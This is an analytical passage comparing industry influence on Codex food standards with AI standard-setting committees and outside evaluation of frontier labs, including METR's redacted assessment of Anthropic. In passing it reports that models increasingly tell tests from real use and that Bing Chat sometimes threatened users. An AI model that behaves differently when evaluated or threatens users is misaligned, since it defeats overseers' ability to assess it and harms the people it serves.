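A more serious problem is how much of the committee the sample missed. If the committee had 200 members, including all 143 people in the sample, companies and consultancies could make up anywhere from 39% to 68% of it, depending on who the other 57 were. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives a later total of more than 300 experts from over 20 countries. At 300 members, 157 would be unaccounted for, and the range would widen to between 26% and 78%. The extremes are unlikely, and several insiders told the group that its list looked accurate.

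Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to assume that some kinds of members were more likely than others to advertise their role. But consultants may be overrepresented because they use LinkedIn to find clients, and government officials may be less inclined to post about their work. No newer count seems to break down the full membership by employer.

The evidence on national committees is firmer because some of them publish their membership lists. They also matter more to the final decision, since only the national bodies vote on JTC 21's standards. Kroet puts the corporate share at 56% in France, 50% in the United Kingdom and 58% in the Netherlands. Corporate Europe Observatory found that civil society made up 4% of the French committee and two of the 89 members of the British one. Amazon, Huawei, IBM and Microsoft were on both the French and British lists.

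### SC 42 and the frontier labs

Nobody appears to have published a full count of participants in SC 42, the international committee. Corporate Europe Observatory cites a 2004 study of ISO standards in general, from more than a decade before SC 42 existed, which found that industry and consultants together made up half of the participants and non-governmental organisations 3%. The names of some SC 42 officers are public. When Corporate Europe Observatory looked, a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired the committee, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia ran some of its working groups. Fort adds that the national standards bodies on SC 42 mostly lack deep expertise in AI, which makes them more dependent on the experts companies send.

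The InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS) runs the American committee that prepares the US position for SC 42. In April 2024, the list of participants on INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* page had 42 entries, including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Apple, IBM and Nvidia. It also included five federal agencies or departments, two universities and one non-profit concerned with existential risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not on the list. However, INCITS's *AI* page names a Google employee as the committee's vice chair, so the list may have been incomplete or Google may have joined later. The chair, secretary and international representative also work for companies.

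Corporate Europe Observatory also does not name OpenAI or Anthropic among the companies on JTC 21. It does name Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which build frontier models but also sell many other AI products. JTC 21's standards are mainly about high-risk uses. The presence of these companies is good evidence of the power of large technology firms in AI standards, but much weaker evidence about whether frontier labs are shaping the rules for dangerous capabilities.

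The labs are easier to find in bodies concerned with testing. NIST (2024) lists Anthropic among the first members of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, alongside Amazon, Apple and Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous behaviour. A later NIST list includes OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and METR, another independent evaluator. The consortium is not a standards committee, and its members do not vote on standards. But a count limited to SC 42 and its national committees could understate the labs' involvement, because it would leave out their work with the US government on evaluation and their meetings with the drafters of the EU's Code of Practice.

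This may be changing in the United States. In June 2026, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) invited industry, government, academia and civil society to join a new INCITS project (*Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). The project will produce a framework for managing risks specific to the most advanced general-purpose models, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The project's participant list will be a better test of the labs' presence than any existing list.

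### Comparing the ratios

On the Codex nutrition committee, industry delegates outnumbered civil society delegates by about 26 to 1 (63.2 to 2.4). In the JTC 21 sample, companies and consultancies outnumbered civil society by 6 to 1 (78 to 13). The two ratios measure different things, so they don't show that AI standard-setting is four times as balanced as food standard-setting.

The Codex figure covers only national delegates, whereas the JTC 21 sample includes both people from national bodies and people from organisations that have no vote. At Codex, such organisations are among the observers. Including observers lowers the Codex ratio to about 8 to 1 on both the nutrition and labelling committees. The national AI committees are more comparable to Codex delegations, and the imbalance there is again much larger.

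| Group counted | Industry to civil society |
|---|---|
| Codex nutrition committee, delegates, 2015–2019 | 26 to 1 |
| Codex labelling committee, delegates, 2016–2023 | 17 to 1 |
| Either Codex committee, delegates and observers | about 8 to 1 |
| Accredited Codex observer organisations | 11 to 1 |
| JTC 21 sample, companies and consultancies | 6 to 1 |
| JTC 21 sample, companies only | 4 to 1 |
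| French AI committee | 14 to 1 |
| British AI committee | about 22 to 1 |

Ratios like these are also unstable because there are so few civil society delegates. One more such delegate at each session of the nutrition committee would have lowered the ratio from 26:1 to 19:1 without changing the discussion much.

The ratio of industry to civil society also leaves out governments. Ministries supplied 59% of the delegates to Codex's nutrition committee and industry supplied 28.5%, whereas companies and consultancies were the majority in the JTC 21 sample. So Codex looks worse than JTC 21 on the ratio but better on industry's share of all participants. The share is more useful to someone who trusts officials to defend the public. A low industry share is less reassuring if the officials come from trade ministries whose job is to help exporters.

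### What attendance leaves out

Most members of a committee do little of its work. An officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people kept track of the work and "maximum five" wrote the standards. If all five work for companies, the balance of the full membership hardly matters at the drafting stage. An audit can give a better picture of who does the work by recording who chaired each group, edited each text and submitted comments. Corporate Europe Observatory looked at the seven international standards related to JTC 21's work that had a named editor, and found that company employees edited six of them.

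A count can also miss coordination. One expert with long experience of AI standards described people from seven countries who raised their hands to make much the same point and turned out to have the same line manager. Recording each participant's employer would reveal that case, but not one in which seven consultants shared an undisclosed client.

Nor does having company staff in a delegation settle what the delegation will argue. On follow-up formula, the most disputed question was whether to ban cross-promotion, which means designing the label of one milk product so that it also advertises another. Boatwright and colleagues list which countries took the public health side and which took the commercial side, and whether each had an industry delegate. Leaving aside countries that they list only for having a civil society delegate, the totals are these:

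| | Public health side | Commercial side |
|---|---|---|
| At least one industry delegate | 6 | 15 |
| No industry delegate | 12 | 8 |

Delegations with an industry member took the commercial side 71% of the time, compared with 40% for the others. This does not prove that the delegates caused the difference, because a country that exports milk powder has its own reasons to oppose a ban and also has more companies that want to attend. Norway and Switzerland supported the public health side even with industry people in their delegations, while Cuba and Zimbabwe took the commercial side without any. Burkina Faso and Mali later gave up their support for the ban when only government officials represented them.

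Companies can also outnumber other participants and still not get what they want. According to an expert who worked on both SC 42 and JTC 21, large American technology firms pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard, as its standard for quality management. A Microsoft employee had edited ISO/IEC 42001 at SC 42 and was also the editor of the European standard. Other experts objected that ISO/IEC 42001 dealt with how an organisation is run, whereas the AI Act deals with products. The committee eventually agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where the Act required. However, the dispute held up the work for more than a year, and some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies welcomed the delay.

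Finally, counting participants does not measure the influence industry has by supplying data. Andrée Dooms of the European Crop Protection Association, which represents pesticide manufacturers, told Avery that industry provided almost all the data that JMPR used to assess pesticide residues. Dooms offered this as a reason for regulators to involve industry.

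## Choosing who assesses the risk and who supplies the data

Before Codex delegates debate a limit on a substance, a panel of scientists tells them how dangerous it is. An industry can therefore influence the standard through its ties to those scientists and through the data they read.

### Keeping the science apart from the decision

JECFA and JMPR assess risk by estimating how much harm a substance does at a given exposure, and Codex's own committees manage risk by deciding how much of that harm to accept. The Codex working principles, which FAO publishes, call this a "functional separation". According to the principles, it protects the integrity of the science, avoids confusion over who does what and reduces conflicts of interest. If a delegate from an exporting country could edit the toxicology, a trade preference could enter the standard as a scientific finding. With the jobs separated,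 the delegate has to argue openly that the extra risk is worth accepting.

FAO's *Draft Risk Analysis Principles* acknowledges that the two sides still have to talk to each other. Under these principles, the additives committee bases its recommendations on JECFA's assessments, but it can send JECFA a more specific request if it wants more guidance. The delegates therefore have some control over what the scientists study. FAO and WHO run both Codex and the expert bodies, so the two jobs are separated within the same institutions.

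Another of the principles gives some leverage to whoever holds the data. If there are signs of a health risk but the data are insufficient, the Commission should not write a standard, although it may write a softer text such as a code of practice. A company that sells a suspect product may therefore gain by withholding its studies. A company with a new additive has an incentive to share them, because Codex will not list the additive until JECFA has assessed it.

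### How the expert bodies reach a finding

FAO and WHO each keep a roster of experts, appointed for five years, and choose from it for each meeting. According to FAO (2013), FAO picks the chemists, who check what an additive consists of or how much of a drug remains in meat, and WHO picks the people who set the acceptable daily intake. Food Safety's *FAO Announces JECFA Roster for 2023-2027* (2023) reports 133 experts from 34 countries on FAO's roster. For WHO's 2026–2030 roster, its own secretariat and an external referee reviewed the applications.

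A place on a roster doesn't guarantee an invitation. The secretariats choose each panel's members for their credentials and to balance expertise, which gives the secretariats considerable discretion when the roster is ten times the size of a panel. Before a meeting, the experts declare any interests connected with the substances on the agenda. FAO and WHO pay the costs of attending, so experts don't need a company to pay for their travel. JMPR works similarly, and FAO describes JMPR's members as specialists from governments and universities who act in a personal capacity.

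Before a meeting, FAO and WHO publish a list of substances due for evaluation and ask for data. Some experts prepare drafts, and the panel then meets to discuss the studies and agree on a finding. For an additive, the main result is usually an acceptable daily intake, the amount a person can eat every day for life without appreciable risk. For a pesticide, JMPR also recommends a maximum residue level. The experts base that level on how much pesticide remains on a crop when farmers use it as approved, then check whether the total amount people eat would stay within the acceptable daily intake.

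Manufacturers supply most of the data because national regulators require safety studies before they approve a product. Few others have a reason to pay for a two-year animal experiment on the product. Many of these studies are unpublished, but JECFA may use them along with the open literature.

### From a rat study to a daily intake

In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer feeds an additive to four groups of rats for two years, at daily doses of 0, 100, 300 and 900 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The rats at 900 develop kidney damage. The rats at 300 have slightly heavier livers but no visible disease, and the rats at 100 look the same as those that ate none.

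The assessors first look for the highest dose without observed harm. If they regard the heavier livers as a harmless adaptation, it is 300. They then divide by a safety factor, normally 100. This allows for people being ten times as sensitive as rats, and for some people being ten times as sensitive as others:

300 ÷ (10 × 10) = 3 mg per kg of body weight a day

A 60 kg adult could therefore consume 180 mg a day, and a 20 kg child could consume 60 mg. If a can of drink contains 50 mg, the child exceeds the limit with the second can. The assessors have to compare the limit with what people, including the heaviest consumers, eat and drink.

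The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs depend on judgement. Some assessors might regard the heavier livers as an early sign of harm. Others might notice that nobody has studied the additive's effect on reproduction, and double the safety factor until someone does.

| Judgement | Dose used | Safety factor | Daily intake per kg | For a 60 kg adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier livers are harmless | 300 mg | 100 | 3 mg | 180 mg |
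| Heavier livers are harmful | 100 mg | 100 | 1 mg | 60 mg |
| Harmless, but a study is missing | 300 mg | 200 | 1.5 mg | 90 mg |
| Harmful, and a study is missing | 100 mg | 200 | 0.5 mg | 30 mg |

The loosest limit is six times the strictest, though all four are based on data from the same rats. An assessor could make any of these choices honestly.

Whoever designs the study makes other choices before the assessors see anything. The dose without observed harm has to be one of the doses the manufacturer tested. If harm begins at about 500, this study gives 300, while a study at 0, 450 and 900 would have given 450 and a limit 50% higher. The number of animals matters too. If a dose harms one rat in twenty, the chance that no rat shows the effect is 8% in a group of 50 and 36% in a group of 20. A smaller study is more likely to miss the harm, so it can produce a higher limit. Assessors know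 this and can reject a small study or ask for a better one, but they can't get from it the information that a larger study would have produced.

Aspartame, the sweetener in Diet Coke, has an acceptable daily intake of up to 40 mg per kg of body weight. This is one hundredth of a 4,000 mg per kg dose used in long-term rat studies. At that limit, a 70 kg adult could consume 2,800 mg a day, or 9 to 14 cans of a drink containing 200 to 300 mg per can.

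### The aspartame review

Two expert groups connected with WHO reviewed aspartame in the summer of 2023. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) convened 25 experts, who classified it as "possibly carcinogenic to humans". The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA) met two weeks later, with 13 members and 13 other experts, and kept the acceptable daily intake at 40 mg per kg of body weight. According to IARC and JECFA's *Summary of findings of the evaluation of aspartame*, the organisers had screened everyone in both groups and found no conflicts of interest.

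The American campaign group U.S. Right to Know disputed this in *Did a Coca-Cola front group sway a WHO review of aspartame?* It reported that at least six of JECFA's 13 members, including the chair and vice-chair, had ties to the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), the industry-funded body whose staff have also sat in national delegations to Codex. The group called this an obvious conflict of interest and concluded that the public should not rely on JECFA's findings.

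Both accounts of the members can be true, because WHO asks about interests connected with the substance under review, whereas the campaign group counted any link to ILSI. The group describes all six links as former. Four people had been in expert groups or panels of ILSI's European branch, one had been on its biotechnology committee, and one had been a trustee of an affiliated institute, which is a closer tie than a place on a panel. The list has no information about payments. It also has no dates, though a tie that ended a year earlier would matter more than one that ended twenty years earlier.

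The list shows that people who had worked with an industry-funded body led the panel and made up nearly half of it. That is a good reason to examine the panel's reasoning more closely, but it doesn't show that the ties changed the result. To judge that, one would want to know what a panel without those ties would have concluded.

IARC's group is the nearest thing to such a panel, and its reading of the evidence was fairly similar. It found three studies that linked sweetened drinks to liver cancer, but could not rule out chance, bias or other causes. Published experiments had also reported more tumours in rats and mice. IARC's experts thought this evidence was limited, partly because two of the studies had not accounted for the tendency of pups from the same litter to respond alike. JECFA considered 12 animal studies of cancer and found limitations in all of them, including the experiments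 by Soffritti and colleagues, the only ones with positive results.

U.S. Right to Know suggests that the ties may explain the two groups' "split decision", but a more ordinary explanation is that they were answering different questions. IARC judges how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer at all, while JECFA judges whether it does harm at the doses people get from food. IARC's classification contains no dose, so it did not say that 40 mg was too much. The comparison isn't perfect, since three JECFA members observed IARC's meeting and IARC told JECFA its result in confidence. JECFA could also have responded to the remaining uncertainty with a larger safety factor, but the disagreement behind the accusation is still smaller than it looks.

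IARC normally considers only public studies. In this case it could also read many of the manufacturers' unpublished studies, because the European Food Safety Authority had collected them in 2011 and put them on its website. Without that access, nobody could have told whether the two groups disagreed because they had different members or because they had read different studies.

### The glyphosate review

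The dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate is harder to settle for that reason. IARC classified it as "probably carcinogenic" in 2015. In May 2016 JMPR concluded it was unlikely to cause cancer in people through their diet. The Guardian then reported that JMPR's chair, Alan Boobis, was also vice-president of ILSI Europe, and that the co-chair, Angelo Moretto, was on the board of an ILSI affiliate. ILSI had received about a million dollars in 2012 from Monsanto, which made glyphosate, and from a pesticide trade association. Boobis said the ILSI work was unpaid.

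These ties were more serious than those in the aspartame case. They were current, the two men held senior positions, and a manufacturer of the substance under review had given money to the organisation. A strict conflict-of-interest rule would have excluded both whatever their private views, because such a rule exists to avoid having to judge people's motives.

But the ties alone cannot explain the conclusion. IARC included farm workers, who are exposed to far more glyphosate than people who eat the crops, while JMPR considered only exposure through food. JMPR also used unpublished company studies that IARC had left out. A few months before JMPR reached its conclusion, the European Food Safety Authority, with a different set of experts, had also found glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer. That is some evidence that the two chairmen did not produce the result, but the European experts relied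 on many of the same company studies, which weakens it. If those studies were misleading, a panel with no ties to ILSI could have made the same mistake.

Whoever runs an expert panel should scrutinize its data as carefully as its members. Changing the members is easier, but the panel may still rely on a study that only its supplier can check.

### Who assesses the risks of AI

No AI body does JECFA's whole job. The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, comes closest in form. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition, which Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to an advisory panel, but these nominees gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full control over the text. The report makes no policy recommendations,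 so it keeps to risk assessment, much as Codex's principles require.

None of the writers lists a frontier lab as an affiliation. They include people who have publicly disagreed about how much evidence should come before regulation, which gives some protection against one school of thought dominating. Companies took part as reviewers. The report's acknowledgements list 18 organisations under "industry", including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and 30 under "civil society". One of the 30 is NASSCOM, the Indian software industry's trade association, so an auditor would need to correct these totals before using them.

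The report summarises existing research and does not test models. It sets no safety limit equivalent to an acceptable daily intake, and a company could not use it to determine whether a model is safe enough to release. JECFA's panels do not run experiments either, but they can draw on studies that regulators have required. Bengio and colleagues had to rely on what researchers and labs chose to publish.

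The United Nations has since set up a wider body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Under the General Assembly's resolution of August 2025, the panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The resolution excludes employees of the UN but not employees of AI companies, so a lab could have up to two people on the panel if they disclosed their jobs. Like the *International AI Safety Report*, the panel is meant to synthesise research, not approve models.

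Government institutes and private evaluators do the testing. The institutes include Britain's AI Security Institute and NIST's testing centre in the United States. The best-known private evaluator is METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that measures what models can do and reviews the labs' own risk reports. METR has carried out pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also works with the British institute and advises the European AI Office, so a mistake or blind spot at METR could affect several governments.

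### What evaluators need from the labs

Evaluators can learn something from a model already on sale, but a serious assessment may also need unreleased models, versions without the usual safeguards, training records and interviews with staff. Governments can sometimes demand part of this (the AI Act lets the European Commission require access to a general-purpose model), but private evaluators have to ask. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), labs usually grant such access through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

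Anthropic has gone further than most companies in opening itself to outside evaluators. In October 2026 it gave a METR team what it calls "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR were working in the company's offices, on its equipment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the equity condition more easily than the operational one, because people who use a company's computers to study its data in its offices depend on it operationally, even if they take none of its money.

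METR does not take payment from Anthropic for this work and asks the public for donations. It does accept free use of models from Anthropic and other labs. This is not comparable to a fee, but an evaluator that had to pay for the same use might be able to do much less.

Staff are another source of dependence, because people who understand frontier models tend to have worked at the labs or to know people who do. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges concludes that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few people, and has only authority that the company could take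 away.

Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that other critics attack evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that has long supported work on the risk of an AI catastrophe. An evaluator might be too lenient because of ties to a lab, or too alarmed because of ties to that movement. As with ILSI, a list of ties does not show which bias, if either, affected the work.

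METR's published work gives some evidence on whether assessors are lenient towards companies they depend on. In May 2026, METR reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report and said that the section did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other things, Anthropic had relied on a survey of its own staff that METR considered too small and badly framed. METR published this while it still needed Anthropic's cooperation, and Anthropic gave it more access afterwards. So dependence did not prevent public criticism, at least of the company's reasoning, but nobody yet knows what would happen if METR called for Anthropic to withdraw a profitable model.

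### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's largest study of a single lab shows what access can achieve and what the lab can still withhold. From August to October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because a lab whose models help build better models could reach dangerous capabilities sooner than its safeguards allow for. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal figures on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. The work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

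METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. On that index, progress had become 1.9 times as fast. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI, but called that estimate very uncertain.

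Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report says that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated purpose was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, and under its agreement it could disclose that there had been redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. METR also listed the important kinds of evidence that it could and could not discuss.

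Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious. If the danger is that AI research is speeding up, publishing how one lab sped up its research could make the danger worse. But the redactions also protect Anthropic from its competitors, and a reader can't tell how much each motive contributed. Whatever the motive, someone with only the public figures has a range of 1.1 to 2.9 and has to trust METR that the hidden evidence supports a number near the middle. METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently.

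Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic therefore had some control over what METR saw as well as over what it published.

Even so, METR found things that no one without access to Anthropic's private data could have found. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in this version Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. From the private data, METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section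 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Redaction is not always this extensive. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on its pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, said that no company had removed anything important to the conclusions, apart from the exceptions it marked. The labs evidently accept some outside reports that keep their evidence. But the lab decides each time, and it has most reason to redact when the evidence is about its most valuable work.

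Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" labs is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of an AI system. Better access would not solve this problem. A toxicologist who distrusts JECFA's choice of 300 over 100 can redo the division with 100 and see what difference it makes. There is no such formula for AI, so the public has to rely on the evaluator's overall judgement, and a standard based on judgement is hard to check unless the evidence is public.

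### What evidence reaches the regulators

Labs and their critics also send evidence to governments directly. Tran and colleagues studied comments on American AI policy and found that businesses cited fewer sources than universities or civil society groups did. They also checked how often commenters cited their own work, because research on public health rules had found that industry did this more than others. About half of the business comments on AI policy cited something by the same organisation, but no type of commenter differed reliably from the rest. Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55% of all self-citations, and only ten of those 38 were businesses.

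When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations, and preprints are common in AI, making up 42% of all the research cited. Tran and colleagues present the difference as a subject for further study, but it does suggest that a regulator who receives a lab's paper should find out whether anyone outside the lab has checked it.

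Counting who cites what also treats university research as separate from industry, which is often untrue in AI. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. They also cite Abdalla and Abdalla, who found that most of the computer science academics they examined had at some point worked for or received money from a large technology company.

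Their most pointed example is an article by 17 researchers, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which argued that far-reaching regulation should have to meet a high standard of evidence. Five of the 17 also held positions at companies, including a vice-president of AI research at Meta, but the article listed only their universities. A later note said that several authors had other affiliations but didn't name them. The aspartame case had the same problem. The article should have listed the company positions, but leaving them out doesn't make its argument wrong.

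The information companies leave out may matter more than what they submit. Casper and colleagues recall that Microsoft's Bing Chat, a search assistant released in February 2023, sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so a count of citations could not detect the omission.

### What outsiders can test without permission

Aspartame is on sale, so Soffritti and colleagues could feed it to rats without asking a manufacturer. Their studies had real flaws, as both IARC and JECFA said, but the two international panels still had to consider the results. A toxicologist who doubts a company's study can do another one, given enough money and a couple of years.

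Outsiders can answer some questions about AI without relying on developers for data. Anyone can pay to use a released model, and researchers can download fully published models and test them however they like. They cannot do this with a lab's unreleased models, which may be its most dangerous. Even a released model may behave differently when tested, and Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

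Outsiders cannot check METR's finding about Anthropic on their own, because it concerns what happens inside the company and the data exist nowhere else. A sceptic who thinks the true figure is 1.2 cannot buy or recreate the evidence, and would have to ask Anthropic for the same access that METR had.

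## Tracing industry proposals through Codex negotiations

The next step after counting participants is to compare what each party asked for with the adopted text.

The revision of Codex's standard for follow-up formula left a good record for tracing industry proposals. New Zealand proposed the revision in 2010, and the nutrition committee argued over the details mainly between 2015 and 2019. The Commission adopted the new text on 28 November 2023, according to *Revisions to Standard for Follow up Formula adopted* (Jukes, 2023). One part covers formula for older infants, aged six to twelve months, and the other covers milk drinks for children aged one to three.

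International Special Dietary Foods Industries (ISDI) represented the formula makers, and the International Dairy Federation represented the dairy sector. Exporting countries such as the United States and New Zealand often took similar positions. WHO, campaign groups and a changing set of mostly poorer countries usually opposed these positions.

### Cross-promotion

Companies usually cross-promote by selling infant formula, follow-up formula and toddler milk in matching packages, sometimes numbered 1, 2 and 3. Where a country bans advertising for infant formula, an advertisement for follow-up formula can still help to sell the infant formula in the matching package. Kenya and Tanzania told the committee that similar labels had led to babies being fed the wrong product.

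By 2019, a draft clause prohibited cross-promotion by name. The United States objected that Codex had no definition of the term and that it could create barriers to trade. ISDI and several exporters called the prohibition too prescriptive. Supporters replied that Codex could add a footnote with WHO's definition, which counts packaging that closely resembles another product's. Australia then proposed different wording, and eleven delegations that had supported the prohibition, including Kenya, Norway and Senegal, agreed to drop the term.

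The replacement clause makes this less of a win for industry than it first appears. As given in the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Report of the Forty-First Session of the Codex Committee on Nutrition* (2020), it bars follow-up formula labelling from referring to infant formula or toddler drinks, "including numbers, text, statements, or images of these products". The final standard keeps that clause. Another clause requires text, images and colours distinct enough to prevent confusion between the products. Supporters of the prohibition also got the word "labelling" included, which in Codex usage covers promotional material displayed near the food as well as the label on the tin.

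However, they failed to replace "refer to" with "resemble", and neither clause mentions brand names. A company can probably keep one brand across its range if the packages are otherwise distinct. It is also unclear whether a "2" on one tin counts as referring to the "1" on the tin beside it.

Countries also disagreed about whether the standard should cite WHO policy at all. The European Union, France and the United States objected to citing a 2016 resolution of the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, because the resolution had "welcomed" WHO's marketing guidance without approving it. The final preamble doesn't name that resolution, but it says that WHO policies and Assembly resolutions may give countries further guidance. This wording is weak, but it goes further than some exporters wanted. The Codex Alimentarius Commission (2023) recorded reservations about parts of the preamble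 from the United States, Panama and Costa Rica.

The committee also split almost evenly over whether to define the toddler drink as a breast-milk substitute. It left the question unresolved in the definition and added a footnote that some countries regulate the product as one. The committee's report lists each side's arguments but seldom identifies who made them, so the item is hard to score.

### Protein

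Industry groups disagreed about protein. The old standard required 3.0 to 5.5 grams per 100 kilocalories, which later research found to be more than babies need. ISDI argued for a minimum of 1.65 grams, relying on recommendations in an Early Nutrition Academy report that Nestlé, Danone, Abbott and other formula companies had helped to fund. Countries with large dairy industries mostly wanted a higher minimum, and the International Dairy Federation also wanted a higher maximum. Dairy companies and formula makers have different interests because dairy companies sell the protein that formula makers buy.

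The new range for older infants is 1.8 to 3.0, and 3.0 was the old minimum. Dairy exporters clearly did not get the maximum they wanted, even though New Zealand, one of the largest exporters, chaired the working group that prepared the drafts.

A footnote in the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Standard for Follow-up Formula for Older Infants and Product for Young Children* (2023) makes the minimum less of a loss for the formula makers than it looks. It allows formula based on ordinary milk protein to contain as little as 1.6 grams if a national or regional authority assesses it on clinical evidence, so a formula with ISDI's 1.65 grams could qualify. ISDI had also asked the committee to replace "clinically evaluated" with "scientifically substantiated", which could have let companies avoid clinical trials, but the committee did not make that change.

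The minimum also matters less than the maximum. A child who drinks half a litre a day, at 65 kilocalories per 100 millilitres, gets 325 kilocalories from it. For that child, raising the minimum from 1.65 to 1.8 grams of protein per 100 kilocalories adds about half a gram a day, while lowering the maximum from 5.5 to 3.0 removes up to 8 grams.

### Sugar

Under the final text, sucrose and fructose "should not be added" to toddler drinks. The text limits other sugars, apart from lactose, to 2.5 grams per 100 kilocalories. Australia and New Zealand had wanted to delete the sentence on sucrose and fructose. "Should not" is weaker than the "shall not" used elsewhere in the standard, but the sentence has no exceptions.

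The rule for older infants does include an "if needed" exception, which lets manufacturers add sucrose and fructose as a source of carbohydrate, up to 20% of the available carbohydrate. At the maximum carbohydrate level, that is 2.8 grams per 100 kilocalories. A WHO representative had argued that such an exception contradicted WHO's advice on sugar. As a result, the rule is stricter for two-year-olds than for eight-month-olds.

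Six countries and an industry group also wanted to allow toddler drinks to contain up to 14 grams of carbohydrate per 100 kilocalories. The committee set the maximum at 12.5 grams but let national authorities allow 14 in products with less than 3.0 grams of protein. Nearly every product with 14 grams of carbohydrate would meet that condition anyway. The carbohydrate supplies 56 of the 100 kilocalories and the minimum 3.5 grams of fat supplies another 31.5, which leaves room for only about 3.1 grams of protein. The protein condition therefore adds little protection beyond the requirement that companies get an authority's permission.

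Finally, the United States and some industry representatives argued that "sweet taste" was too subjective to enforce. The committee still banned ingredients added to toddler drinks "with the purpose of" making them taste sweeter. A company might get around this by citing another purpose for the ingredient, since an ingredient can have several, as Australia pointed out during the talks.

### Scoring the result

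The table scores ten items from the point of view of industry and the exporting countries that supported it.

| Issue | What they asked for | Final text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The term "cross-promotion" | Leave it out | Left out | Win |
| Label design | Fewer restrictions on text, images and colours | No references to other formulas; labels must be distinct | Loss |
| WHO policies and resolutions | No mention | Mentioned in the preamble as possible guidance | Split |
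| Maximum protein, older infants | A higher maximum (dairy) | 3.0 g, down from 5.5 g | Loss |
| Minimum protein, older infants | 1.65 g (formula makers); a higher figure (dairy) | 1.8 g, or 1.6 g with an authority's assessment | Split |
| Evidence for protein below 1.8 g | "Scientifically substantiated" | Clinical evidence | Loss |
| Sucrose and fructose, older infants | Few restrictions | Allowed if needed, up to 20% of carbohydrate | Split |
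| Sucrose and fructose, toddlers | Delete the prohibition | "Should not be added" | Loss |
| Maximum carbohydrate, toddlers | 14 g | 12.5 g, or 14 g with permission | Split |
| Sweetening ingredients, toddlers | No ban | Banned if added for sweetness | Loss |

Industry had one win, five losses and four splits. Another reader might call the ban on sweetening ingredients a split because of the loophole, or give more weight to sugar than to the preamble, but it would still be hard to conclude from this table that industry dictated the standard.

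The table also doesn't show that industry had little influence. Negotiators often ask for more than they expect to get, so industry may have wanted a split outcome all along. The table also omits the question of whether the products should have a standard at all. WHO has long considered the products unnecessary, and one observer told the Commission in 2023 that the standard encouraged a market for them, but accepted that some rules were needed because the market was growing.

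The table also omits at least one place where the text may be too lax. The European Union, Norway and Switzerland supported adoption but objected that the maximum for vitamin A in toddler drinks was high enough to take children over the safe intake. The main study of the negotiation follows three disputes, none of them about vitamin A.

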